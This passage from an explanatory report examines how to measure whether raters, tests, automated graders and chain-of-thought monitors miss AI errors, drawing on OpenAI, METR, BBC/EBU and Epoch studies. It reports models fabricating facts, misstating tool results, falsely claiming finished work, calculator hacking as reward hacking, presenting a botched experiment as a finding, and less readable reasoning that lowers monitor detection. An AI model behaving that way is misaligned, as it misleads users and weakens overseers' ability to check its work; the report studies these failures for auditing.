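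The 24% is a share of the outputs that CriticGPT flagged, not of all the "flawless" outputs, and the paper does not give the number of flagged outputs or their share of the whole. If CriticGPT flagged half the outputs, the confirmed problems would amount to 12% of the "flawless" data. If it flagged a tenth, they would amount to 2.4%. The paper's abstract puts the number of errors found in the hundreds. Outputs that CriticGPT didn't flag could also have contained errors, but nobody in this exercise reviewed them.

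The team also ran a check without critiques, in which a second contractor rated outputs that another contractor had called "flawless". The second rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. This figure is closer to what an auditor wants, which is roughly the share of approved outputs that are wrong, because no critic had picked out the suspicious outputs. It could be too low, because a second contractor is likely to overlook much of what the first one overlooked, or too high, because some of the poor ratings may reflect a difference in taste.

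The 24% comes only from flagged outputs, which are more likely to contain errors, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that critiques help people find four times as many errors. The reviewers of these outputs had also just read an argument that the output was faulty. An auditor could measure how much this swayed them by mixing in some critiques of made-up problems and counting how often reviewers agreed.

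The study establishes that raters approved serious errors in the data that trained a production model, but not that the training made such errors more common. The outputs predate the training on their ratings, so that round of training did not cause the missed errors. The effect of those errors on the model depends on whether raters missed them at random or mainly in one kind of answer, such as confident, well-organised ones. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have had to re-grade ChatGPT's answers to the same requests from before and after the training. The model is also long out of date, so neither percentage applies to the chatbots of 2026.

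### Code that passes its tests

A more recent case, from programming, has two verdicts on each output. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and a program runs tests to check whether the patch fixes the problem. AI developers use similar tests to reward models in training, so the tests are the usual evaluator here.

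For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They covered three of the benchmark's projects and 95 of its problems. The maintainers judged 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

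The models' patches passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts (56%). The maintainers would have accepted only a third to a half as many. But they also rejected 32% of the human patches, all of which the projects had once accepted. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for the human patches. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, which means they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

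The human patches serve the same purpose as the untouched correct outputs in the protocol, and they changed the result a great deal, since the average gap would have been 35 points without them. The adjustment is fairly rough, though, because it assumes that maintainers reject good patches by a model as often as good patches by a person. METR also notes that maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches.

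Maintainers can also reject patches that work. METR asked for the main reason for each rejection and distinguished patches that failed to solve the problem, patches that broke other code, and patches that were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two kinds are errors that the tests missed, since clumsy but working code misleads nobody about whether it works. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many of the rejections were for functional errors, so style does not explain the whole gap. But the tests' false-positive rate, in the sense used here, must be lower than the headline suggests.

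In a departure from the protocol, the maintainers knew the first evaluator's verdict, which may have made them too lenient. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks on old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to ignore the lack of new tests, which a project would normally expect with a patch.

The comparison between models is suggestive but weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems, against 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the maintainers more often found that its passing patches had failed to fix the problem. Training that rewards passing tests could produce this pattern, but so could the larger number of passing patches for maintainers to reject. The two models also differ in many ways besides the rewards they received. In later Claude models, the main changes were fewer failed tests and then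 better-written code. Across all five models, the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments grew by about 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had led the field on release, the estimated growth fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. METR treats the trend as weak evidence.

METR had run a similar but smaller study, with 18 tasks and one model. Its own staff reviewed four patches that had passed the tests and found none ready to merge. The tasks were much harder than those in the later study, since the human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17. The two results are therefore not comparable, and four patches are too few for an estimate.

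The problems in both studies came from real software projects, but they were not a sample of what people ask coding assistants to do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after a maintainer objects. METR does not interpret the rejections as a limit on what the models can do, and it notes that newer models might do better.

### News, research work and mental health

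Most other re-grading of recent systems includes only the experts' verdict. The largest example is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study organised by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In the study, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The broadcasters asked their own questions about the news instead of sampling users' conversations. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

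Expert graders found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to the BBC/EBU report. Sourcing problems were the most common kind, appearing in 31% of answers. For instance, an answer might credit a false claim to a broadcaster. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had them in less than 25%. Including minor problems, 81% of the answers were flawed, according to coverage by ASIS International, a professional association for security managers.

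The BBC's earlier round, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news. ASIS International gives 37% as the comparable figure for the later round. The drop is an improvement for users if the journalists applied the same standard both times. But the figures don't show whether the problems that went away were obvious ones or ones that readers would have missed, and the false-positive rate could have risen while the total fell. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

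Sourcing problems matter especially here because a reference makes an answer look better supported, and few readers are likely to open the link. A companion BBC/EBU guide to the errors also lists overconfident tone and undue sensitivity to how the user words a question, including sycophancy. All of these could win a reader's approval without making the answer more accurate. Whether they did is unknown, because the study had no panel of ordinary readers. Adding one would cost little, since the journalists' grading, the expensive half of the audit, is already done. Ordinary readers could spend a minute or two on each archived answer and mark whether they trusted it, and the auditor could compare their verdicts with the journalists'.

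The journalists work for organisations with a stake in the result. Assistants use and sometimes misrepresent these organisations' reporting, and the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce the law on information integrity more firmly. That stake doesn't make the verdicts wrong, and journalists are well placed to know what their own outlet reported. But it is a good reason to use an outside adjudicator and to include some planted answers, both correct and incorrect.

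Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, graded longer pieces of work by hand. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, analysing data centres and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, its own workspace, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the items on the list that Epoch uses to judge its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

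Epoch followed this with newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so leading on benchmarks does not guarantee work that Epoch would accept from its staff.

A score of 65% does not mean that 35% of the work was wrong, because a cluttered chart loses points without misinforming anyone, and a report can satisfy most of the list and still reach a false conclusion. The second problem occurred in the October round, when GPT-6 Astra was assigned a small experiment on other models and set their limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the write-up could have accepted the finding,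 because the evidence against it was in the experiment's settings.

Hong and colleagues also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it is sensible for a test of what remains difficult, but the average then describes the harder part of Epoch's work. An audit of production outputs would have to include easy requests, since users make those too.

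In conversations about mental health, the user may be the worst judge of the answer. Someone with a delusion may prefer a chatbot that agrees, and someone who depends on a chatbot emotionally may reward it for deepening the attachment. Thumbs-up ratings would count those outputs as successes, so a clinician's judgement is more useful here. A random sample would contain few of these conversations, so the auditor would need to over-sample them.

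OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, released on 3 October 2025 after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that this work reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. The addendum compares the August and October versions on two new sets of test conversations. The share of acceptable outputs rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on those about emotional reliance.

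Language models, not clinicians, graded those test sets. The addendum gives no rate of agreement among the clinicians or between them and the automated graders, so it is hard to tell how much of a change in scores a different panel of clinicians would endorse. OpenAI also built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. This selection guarantees the old model a low score, so the improvement on these tests is probably larger than what users experienced. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with known answers, the October version did slightly worse, with invented answers rising from 49% to 52%.

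### When experts disagree or are fooled

Four maintainers rejected a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted, mainly over finishing touches. They rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, and gave about 85% of them a rating of at least 80%. Deciding whether a patch is good enough to accept is partly a matter of taste, but graders can usually judge whether it fixes the bug without relying on taste. The rejections therefore give an auditor less reason to doubt that "wrong" has a firm meaning than the one-third figure alone would suggest.

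McAleese and colleagues likewise found that their contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed much more often about whether a critique had caught a particular bug described in the form. An audit should therefore ask each expert to name a specific error and its consequence. For the median function described earlier, the expert would write that it returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 when the answer should be 2.5. The adjudicator can check this in seconds by running the function, regardless of how many people had approved it.

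The adjudicator should be new to the output. Contractors in the OpenAI study typically rated their own critiques higher than independent reviewers did, so experts are poor judges of disputes about their own work.

Adjudication cannot help when both experts approve the same error, because no dispute reaches the adjudicator. Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how many errors both experts missed. Suppose the first expert finds 50 errors, the second finds 48, and 40 appear on both lists. The second expert caught 40 of the first's 50, or 80%. If the two work independently and all errors are equally hard to find, the second expert's 48 should also be about 80% of the total, which makes the total about 60. Together they found 58, so both missed about two.

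That calculation misses the errors that matter most in this audit. If the sample contains another 15 errors that would look right to almost any specialist, neither list will include them and the estimate will still be 60. Training against human judgement could produce such errors.

Planted errors reveal the problem only if they are as hard to spot as the model's own. Human contractors made the errors in the OpenAI study, and no training process had selected those errors for their effect on raters. A better test uses real model errors from tasks with answer keys. The auditor collects outputs that the key shows to be wrong and sends them to the experts without the key, along with correct outputs and the rest of the sample. The share of wrong outputs that the experts approve measures how often they miss the model's own mistakes.

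McAleese and colleagues ran such an experiment with difficult competition programming problems. They sampled ChatGPT repeatedly until they had pairs of solutions in which one passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, and critiques from an early model did not help significantly. The researchers concluded that, with enough sampling, they could build sets of solutions that people struggled to tell apart.

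This is a warning for any audit, because reinforcement learning also generates many outputs and favours those that evaluators approve. But the contractors worked under conditions that a good protocol would rule out. An expert who can run a program on a wide range of inputs, without a time limit, should do better than one who can only read it. Repeating the experiment under audit conditions would measure how much better. The result would apply most directly to programming and mathematics, where answer keys are available. Applying it to legal advice or medical answers would mean assuming that errors there are about as hard to see.

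Errors that fool the experts also make the measured difference between models too small when the new model's errors are harder to see. In the worked example, the new model makes 60 errors per 1,000 outputs and raters approve 48 of them. Suppose the experts miss ten errors, all among those 48, because an error that fools a specialist will usually fool a hurried rater too. They find 50 errors, of which raters approved 38, so the measured false-positive rate is 76% instead of 80%. Raters approved 60 of the old model's 100 errors. Suppose the experts miss only five of those 60, because the old model's errors are easier to see. Its measured rate is then 58% instead of 60%, and the measured rise between the two models shrinks from 20 percentage points to 18.

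If the new model's errors were much better disguised, the measured rise could shrink further or disappear. An audit that finds no increase is weaker evidence than one that finds a large increase, provided that adjudication has removed most of the cases where experts wrongly marked a correct output as an error, which have the opposite effect. The approved-but-wrong share is easier to defend as a minimum than as an exact figure, because each adjudicated error has a specific fault that another specialist can check.

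## Automated grading of real conversations by developers

A language model can grade a million outputs, which is impractical for an expert who spends 50 minutes on each. Since 2025, OpenAI has used automated graders to estimate how often its models state falsehoods or deceive users in conversations like those people have with ChatGPT. These estimates reflect production use much more closely than the laboratory experiments do. Their weakness is that the grader's errors can be as common as the behaviour it is meant to detect.

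### How a developer gets a rate

The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow it to use their data, and software removes identifying details. The developer also writes a prompt that defines one kind of bad output, and a language model, the grader, uses this definition to label every output in the sample. To find invented tool results, for instance, the developer might instruct the grader to compare what the assistant told the user with what its tools returned. The developer then reports the share of outputs that the grader flags.

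The grading model and its prompt have to stay the same between measurements. Otherwise, the rate can change even when the assistant's behaviour has not. A fixed grader also repeats its mistakes, so two rates can be comparable even if both are wrong.

The choice of conversations matters just as much. Without web access, OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning model gave wrong answers to 40% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. With web access, and on prompts chosen to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, fewer than 5% of its outputs contained a major factual error.

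### Factual errors in GPT-5's outputs

That second figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that the company published with the model in August 2025. OpenAI compared two new models with the ones they replaced. The faster model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking succeeded o3. Both gpt-5-thinking and o3 are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. A grader with web access picked out the factual claims in each output and checked them. OpenAI gives the results in a chart:

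| Model | Claims with an error | Outputs with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

Some of gpt-5-main's improvement per output may come from its outputs containing fewer claims. They averaged about 6.5 claims, compared with about 7.8 for GPT-4o, and an output with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The two reasoning models were closer in number of claims, so the number of claims explains little of the much larger drop from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

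OpenAI checked the grader by having people judge the same claims independently, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. Disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with the error rates being measured, which range from 4.5% to 12.9%. If the published rate for gpt-5-thinking is correct, a grader that approved every claim by that model would be right more than 95% of the time. OpenAI does not say what mix of claims people checked or how many disagreements were false alarms by the grader, so readers cannot correct the published rates.

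OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that people had missed. This is somewhat reassuring about the grader. It also means that people had accepted wrong claims, which is what an audit would count. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened, and it does not describe the people's expertise or how much time they had.

### Deception in the model's reasoning

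The GPT-5 card also gives a rate of deceptive answers, which OpenAI defines as those that misrepresent the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The company acknowledges that training can cause deception by rewarding models for tricking fallible graders. To reduce it, OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

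OpenAI then used another language model to monitor the chains of thought in a large set of conversations representative of production. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's outputs and about 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. These figures include both minor and more serious cases. In OpenAI's breakdown, gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in only one category, leaving out citations its instructions required. In many of those cases, it had no relevant source to cite.

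The monitor can only find deception that shows in the model's reasoning. If the model writes in its reasoning that it never ran a test and then tells the user that the test passed, the monitor can compare the two. But a model that has learned to write plausible, faulty code, like the median function described earlier, may show no sign of it in its reasoning. The 2.1% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often outputs mislead evaluators.

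### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The correction for experts' mistakes also works for an automated grader, though the usual terms are different. Sensitivity, which OpenAI calls recall, is the share of bad outputs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it leaves alone. In these terms:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

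Suppose a grader flags 2% of outputs as deceptive, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. The true rate of deception is then 0.01 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3%. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, about half of the 200 flags are false alarms. If the specificity is just one percentage point lower, at 0.98, false alarms alone would produce all 200 flags, and the true rate would be zero.

People would have to check the grader on about 9,500 good outputs to measure a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

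OpenAI estimated the monitor's recall at 84% and its precision at 81%, using an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends heavily on how common deception is in the test set. Suppose a monitor catches 84% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If half the test conversations are deceptive, about 98% of its flags are right, but if only 2% are deceptive, about 46% are. OpenAI does not report its test set's composition or how often the monitor wrongly flags honest conversations, so the 81% may not hold in production.

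The published figures still put bounds on the true rates of deception. The monitor flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's outputs, so it cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 2.1% of the honest ones. Assuming the monitor's sensitivity of 84%, the true rate for gpt-5-thinking is between zero, if every flag was a false alarm, and 2.5%, if none was. If the monitor had the same error rates on o3, the true rate for that model is between 3.3% and 5.7%.

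The difference between the models is much less uncertain, at 3.2 to 3.3 percentage points for any false-alarm rate in that range. This estimate assumes that the monitor works equally well on both models' reasoning, and it ignores sampling error and any error in the 84%. Even so, the evidence that this kind of deception fell is much stronger than the evidence for how common it was in either model.

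OpenAI could narrow the range cheaply by having people check a random sample of the production flags. Checking 400 would be enough to estimate the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, to within about four percentage points. If 81% of the flags were correct, at least 1.7% of gpt-5-thinking's outputs would be deceptive by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI would also need to check unflagged outputs to find out how many deceptive ones the monitor had missed.

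### Simulating a release before it happens

The GPT-5 card describes models at the time of release. OpenAI researchers later developed a way to forecast a model's behaviour and then check the forecast against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from June 2026, call this deployment simulation. (Williams also led the experiments with simulated users' thumbs-up ratings described earlier.) The procedure has five steps:

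1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next output, in conditions as close to production as the team can make them.
3. An automated audit searches the new outputs for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grader prompt for each behaviour and measures how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
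5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

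The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, 11 of them forms of disallowed content such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included several forms of deception. GPT-5 Thinking graded the conversations and could read the model's chain of thought for the deception categories.

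Williams and colleagues first tested whether simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts.

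That comparison does not cover deception, because the difficult prompts cover only disallowed content. Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test gave no direction. Without the 1.5 threshold, the scores were closer, at 20 and 16 out of 27. Across all the tracked behaviours, including deception, simulation was right 84% of the time when the rate changed by at least 1.5.

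### A forecast no better than assuming no change

Predicting how common a behaviour will be is harder than predicting whether it will become more or less common. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7.

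The simplest alternative to simulation is a no-change rule, which assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. Williams and colleagues preregistered the prediction that simulation would beat this rule, publicly recording the prediction and the scoring method before seeing the outcomes. The prediction failed because, although simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, its average score was no better than the rule's (p = 0.66, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

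The team filed its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts after the release, but before anyone had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, it corrected two mistakes in the data for the rival methods. Simulation did not beat the no-change rule at any of the three stages. It scored better than estimates derived from the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat that as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

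Three kinds of deception had by far the largest effect on the comparison with the no-change rule: fabricated facts, calculator hacking and false claims about tools. The table gives the rates for all seven behaviours on the list that involve misrepresenting something to the user:

| Flags per 100,000 outputs | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents something as true that its reasoning indicates is not (fabricated facts) | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
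| Claims to have finished a task when it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched (calculator hacking) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

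Simulation correctly forecast that false claims about tool results would triple. It also forecast that the rate of fabricated facts, the most common of the seven categories, would halve, but that rate rose by a fifth.

Williams and colleagues attribute the overall failure partly to the small difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Many rates hardly changed, which favours a rule that predicts no change, and the simulation has its own bias, which matters most when rates change little. Where rates did change by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation came closer than the no-change rule for 8 of 11 behaviours. But a developer deciding whether to release a model does not yet know which rates will change, so it cannot consider only those cases.

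The observed rates may be more useful than the forecasts. The last column adds up to about 1,113 per 100,000. If no output received two labels, that is 1.1% of outputs, up from about 0.9% for GPT-5.2. These totals are not comparable with the 2.1% in the GPT-5 card because the definitions and grading differ.

At such low rates, most of even a very good grader's flags could be mistakes. A grader with a specificity of 99.7% would raise about 300 false alarms per 100,000, nearly as many as the flags for fabricated facts. The researchers reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but they don't report the graders' sensitivity or specificity. Comparing forecasts with outcomes doesn't show how accurate the grader is, because the same grader produced both. A close match means the team predicted the grader's verdicts well, but those verdicts could still be wrong.

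### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaved as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This is a clear case of a production model misrepresenting its work, and its developer attributes the behaviour to training.

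The observed rate had fallen to 11.0 per 100,000 outputs by GPT-5.2, and the simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The observed rate for GPT-5.4 was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the rate for GPT-5.2.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Because the model and the conversations matched production, any remaining difference had to come mainly from the simulated environment, which turned out to be the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated the outputs with different software from what serves users, and they have since fixed this. A behaviour that depends on a browser tool may be especially sensitive to such differences.

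Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit in the third step can find new problems. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.1's release retrospectively, the audit found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the public did. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, the researchers conclude that no new kind occurred more often than about 3 times per 100,000 outputs. But an audit could easily miss deception that looks like good work, however often it appears.

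### What later system cards report

OpenAI began publishing forecasts of this kind in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026). OpenAI predicted about 47 harassment violations per 100,000 outputs, and the graders later flagged about 63. The card gives its deception estimates only in a chart. OpenAI used them mainly to look for large increases and concluded that a very large one was unlikely.

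In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported deception rates, again in a chart, with some higher and others lower than GPT-5.4's. Fabricated facts appeared to increase. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused some false alarms in this category, and that it may have affected the two models differently. A false alarm could occur if, for example, the software replaced a company's name with a placeholder and the model then answered as if it knew the company. OpenAI also warns that the estimates are probably biased, because replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself did not reproduce the rates seen in production.

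For factual errors, the GPT-5.5 card covers only conversations in which users had reported a mistake by an earlier model. Those conversations are useful for checking whether a new model repeats known errors, but they are a poor measure of how often errors occur in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) takes the same approach to factual errors. For deception, its sections on hallucinations and alignment report tests designed to provoke it and a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, but no rate for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In the simulation, the monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour, such as overstating confidence or claiming success too readily, in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of those by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged severe misbehaviour in 0.06% and 0.14% respectively. OpenAI cautions that its employees' use is not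 a direct guide to how the model behaves with the public.

A fall in flags is also harder to interpret for Astra. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than its predecessor's to contain evidence of misbehaviour, and that Astra has much more control over what it writes there. Less readable reasoning lowers the monitor's sensitivity. If the true rate of deception stayed at 2% and the specificity at 99.9%, but the sensitivity dropped from 84% to 50%, the flagged rate would fall from about 1.8% to 1.1%, a drop of 38%. For comparison, the low-severity flags in the coding simulation fell by 30%.

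Some of Astra's improvement does not depend on its reasoning, though. In one test, OpenAI asked the models a question that would normally need a web search, gave them no search tool, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention that the tool was missing. The predecessor failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks selected to provoke false reports of completed work, the predecessor misrepresented what it had done four times as often. These results make a real reduction in deception more likely, but they come from artificial situations and do not measure how often deception occurs in production.

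Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test more often, in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.8% in the original work, which came from several models. Excluding tasks in which either model showed such signs barely changed the reduction in severe flags. But this excludes only cases where a model stated its suspicion, so replayed conversations may not remain as convincing to future models as they were to GPT-5.2.

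### The developer's choices

In all of these measurements, OpenAI chose the conversations, the categories and the grader, and decided which results to publish. Between the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 generations, it increased the number of misalignment categories for coding from 6 to 11. It also warns that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the newest ones, because policies, graders and data change. Outsiders therefore can't infer a trend from the published rates.

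Some of the choices leave out important uses. The simulation study covered only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business customers on the Enterprise plan, the coding product Codex, and traffic from other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons it also excluded every conversation with an attached file. The sample therefore omits cases such as a lawyer uploading a contract for a summary, where an unnoticed mistake could be expensive. The choice of dates also matters, because rates can vary considerably from week to week within one release.

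OpenAI also says that simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The simulation regenerates only one output per conversation, so it may miss behaviour that develops as the model learns about a particular user, though preliminary experiments with several outputs did not noticeably improve the estimates.

OpenAI could fill some of these gaps by widening the sample. But a larger sample still would not show whether an evaluator would have approved the flagged outputs, so OpenAI could not use it to calculate a false-positive rate or an approved-but-wrong share.

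*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses language models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user is becoming upset or frustrated, then look for something the assistant did wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the assistant kept promising to work in the background and deliver the result later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

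The method found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed. But it starts from conversations that are going badly, and a successfully misleading answer leaves the user satisfied. In another of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, possibly more than the user intended. The problem was discovered only because the user ran the macro and complained. If the user hadn't noticed the deleted rows, the conversation would have ended pleasantly and the search would probably have missed it.

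OpenAI already has most of what it needs to measure approval. At the 2.1% rate in the GPT-5 card, a sample of 100,000 outputs contains about 2,100 flagged ones. If experts confirmed 70% of those, the company would have about 1,470 wrong outputs per model, enough to detect a five-point difference in false-positive rates. It could then mix them with correct outputs and show them to ordinary raters. Even with nine correct outputs for every wrong one, the raters' verdicts would cost about $74,000 per model at the $5 each estimated earlier, excluding the experts' fees. One wrong output in ten is still more than raters would normally see from such a model, and the result would cover only deception that the monitor can detect.

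## What rater-agreement and audit statistics would show

A developer could publish statistics about its raters without disclosing any conversations. A common one is inter-rater agreement, which is how often two people judging the same output give the same verdict. Collecting it is easy because the developer only has to send some outputs to two raters instead of one and needs no experts. But it is a poor measure of how many errors the raters miss.

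### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high by luck. If two raters each approve 90% of outputs at random, without reading them, both will approve 81% and both will reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if they kept their approval rates but gave verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If these two raters agree on 90% of outputs, kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. If each approved half of the outputs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

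*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four language models to judge legal answers and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. The judges agreed 84.3% of the time on faithfulness, but kappa was lower there than for correctness or completeness, which can happen when most answers get the same label. Only 1.2% of preferences reversed when the researchers rebuilt the preference data from the other judges' labels. This makes the judges nearly interchangeable, but they could still share the same mistakes.

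Two careful people can also agree because they have the same incomplete information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Two researchers scored each question independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average initial score was about 31 out of 100, which puts kappa at about 0.75 if both scorers awarded points equally often. The companies then sent clarifications, corrections and new information, and the average score rose by almost ten points.

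### Perfect agreement on wrong answers

Suppose 700 of 1,000 outputs are right, 100 are plainly wrong and 200 are convincingly wrong. Every rater approves the right outputs and the convincing errors, and rejects the plain errors. Raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. But 200 of the 900 approved outputs (22%) are wrong, and the raters approved 200 of the 300 wrong outputs, an evaluator false-positive rate of 67%. The median function described earlier could be one of the convincing errors, because every rater who tries it only on the list 3, 1, 2 will approve it.

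Now suppose the developer hires more careful raters, each of whom independently catches half of the convincing errors:

| | Original raters | More careful raters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 100% | 90% |
| Kappa | 1 | 0.69 |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 22% | 12.5% |
| Evaluator false-positive rate | 67% | 33% |

The careful raters miss half as many errors as the original group but score worse on both measures of agreement, so a developer that chose its raters by agreement would keep the original group.

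When a question has one right answer, the rate at which two raters disagree sets a lower limit on their average error rate. At least one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so if they disagree on 20% of outputs, their average error rate is at least 10%. The disagreement rate doesn't set a corresponding upper limit, because both raters can make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are also worse for training, because they don't average out.

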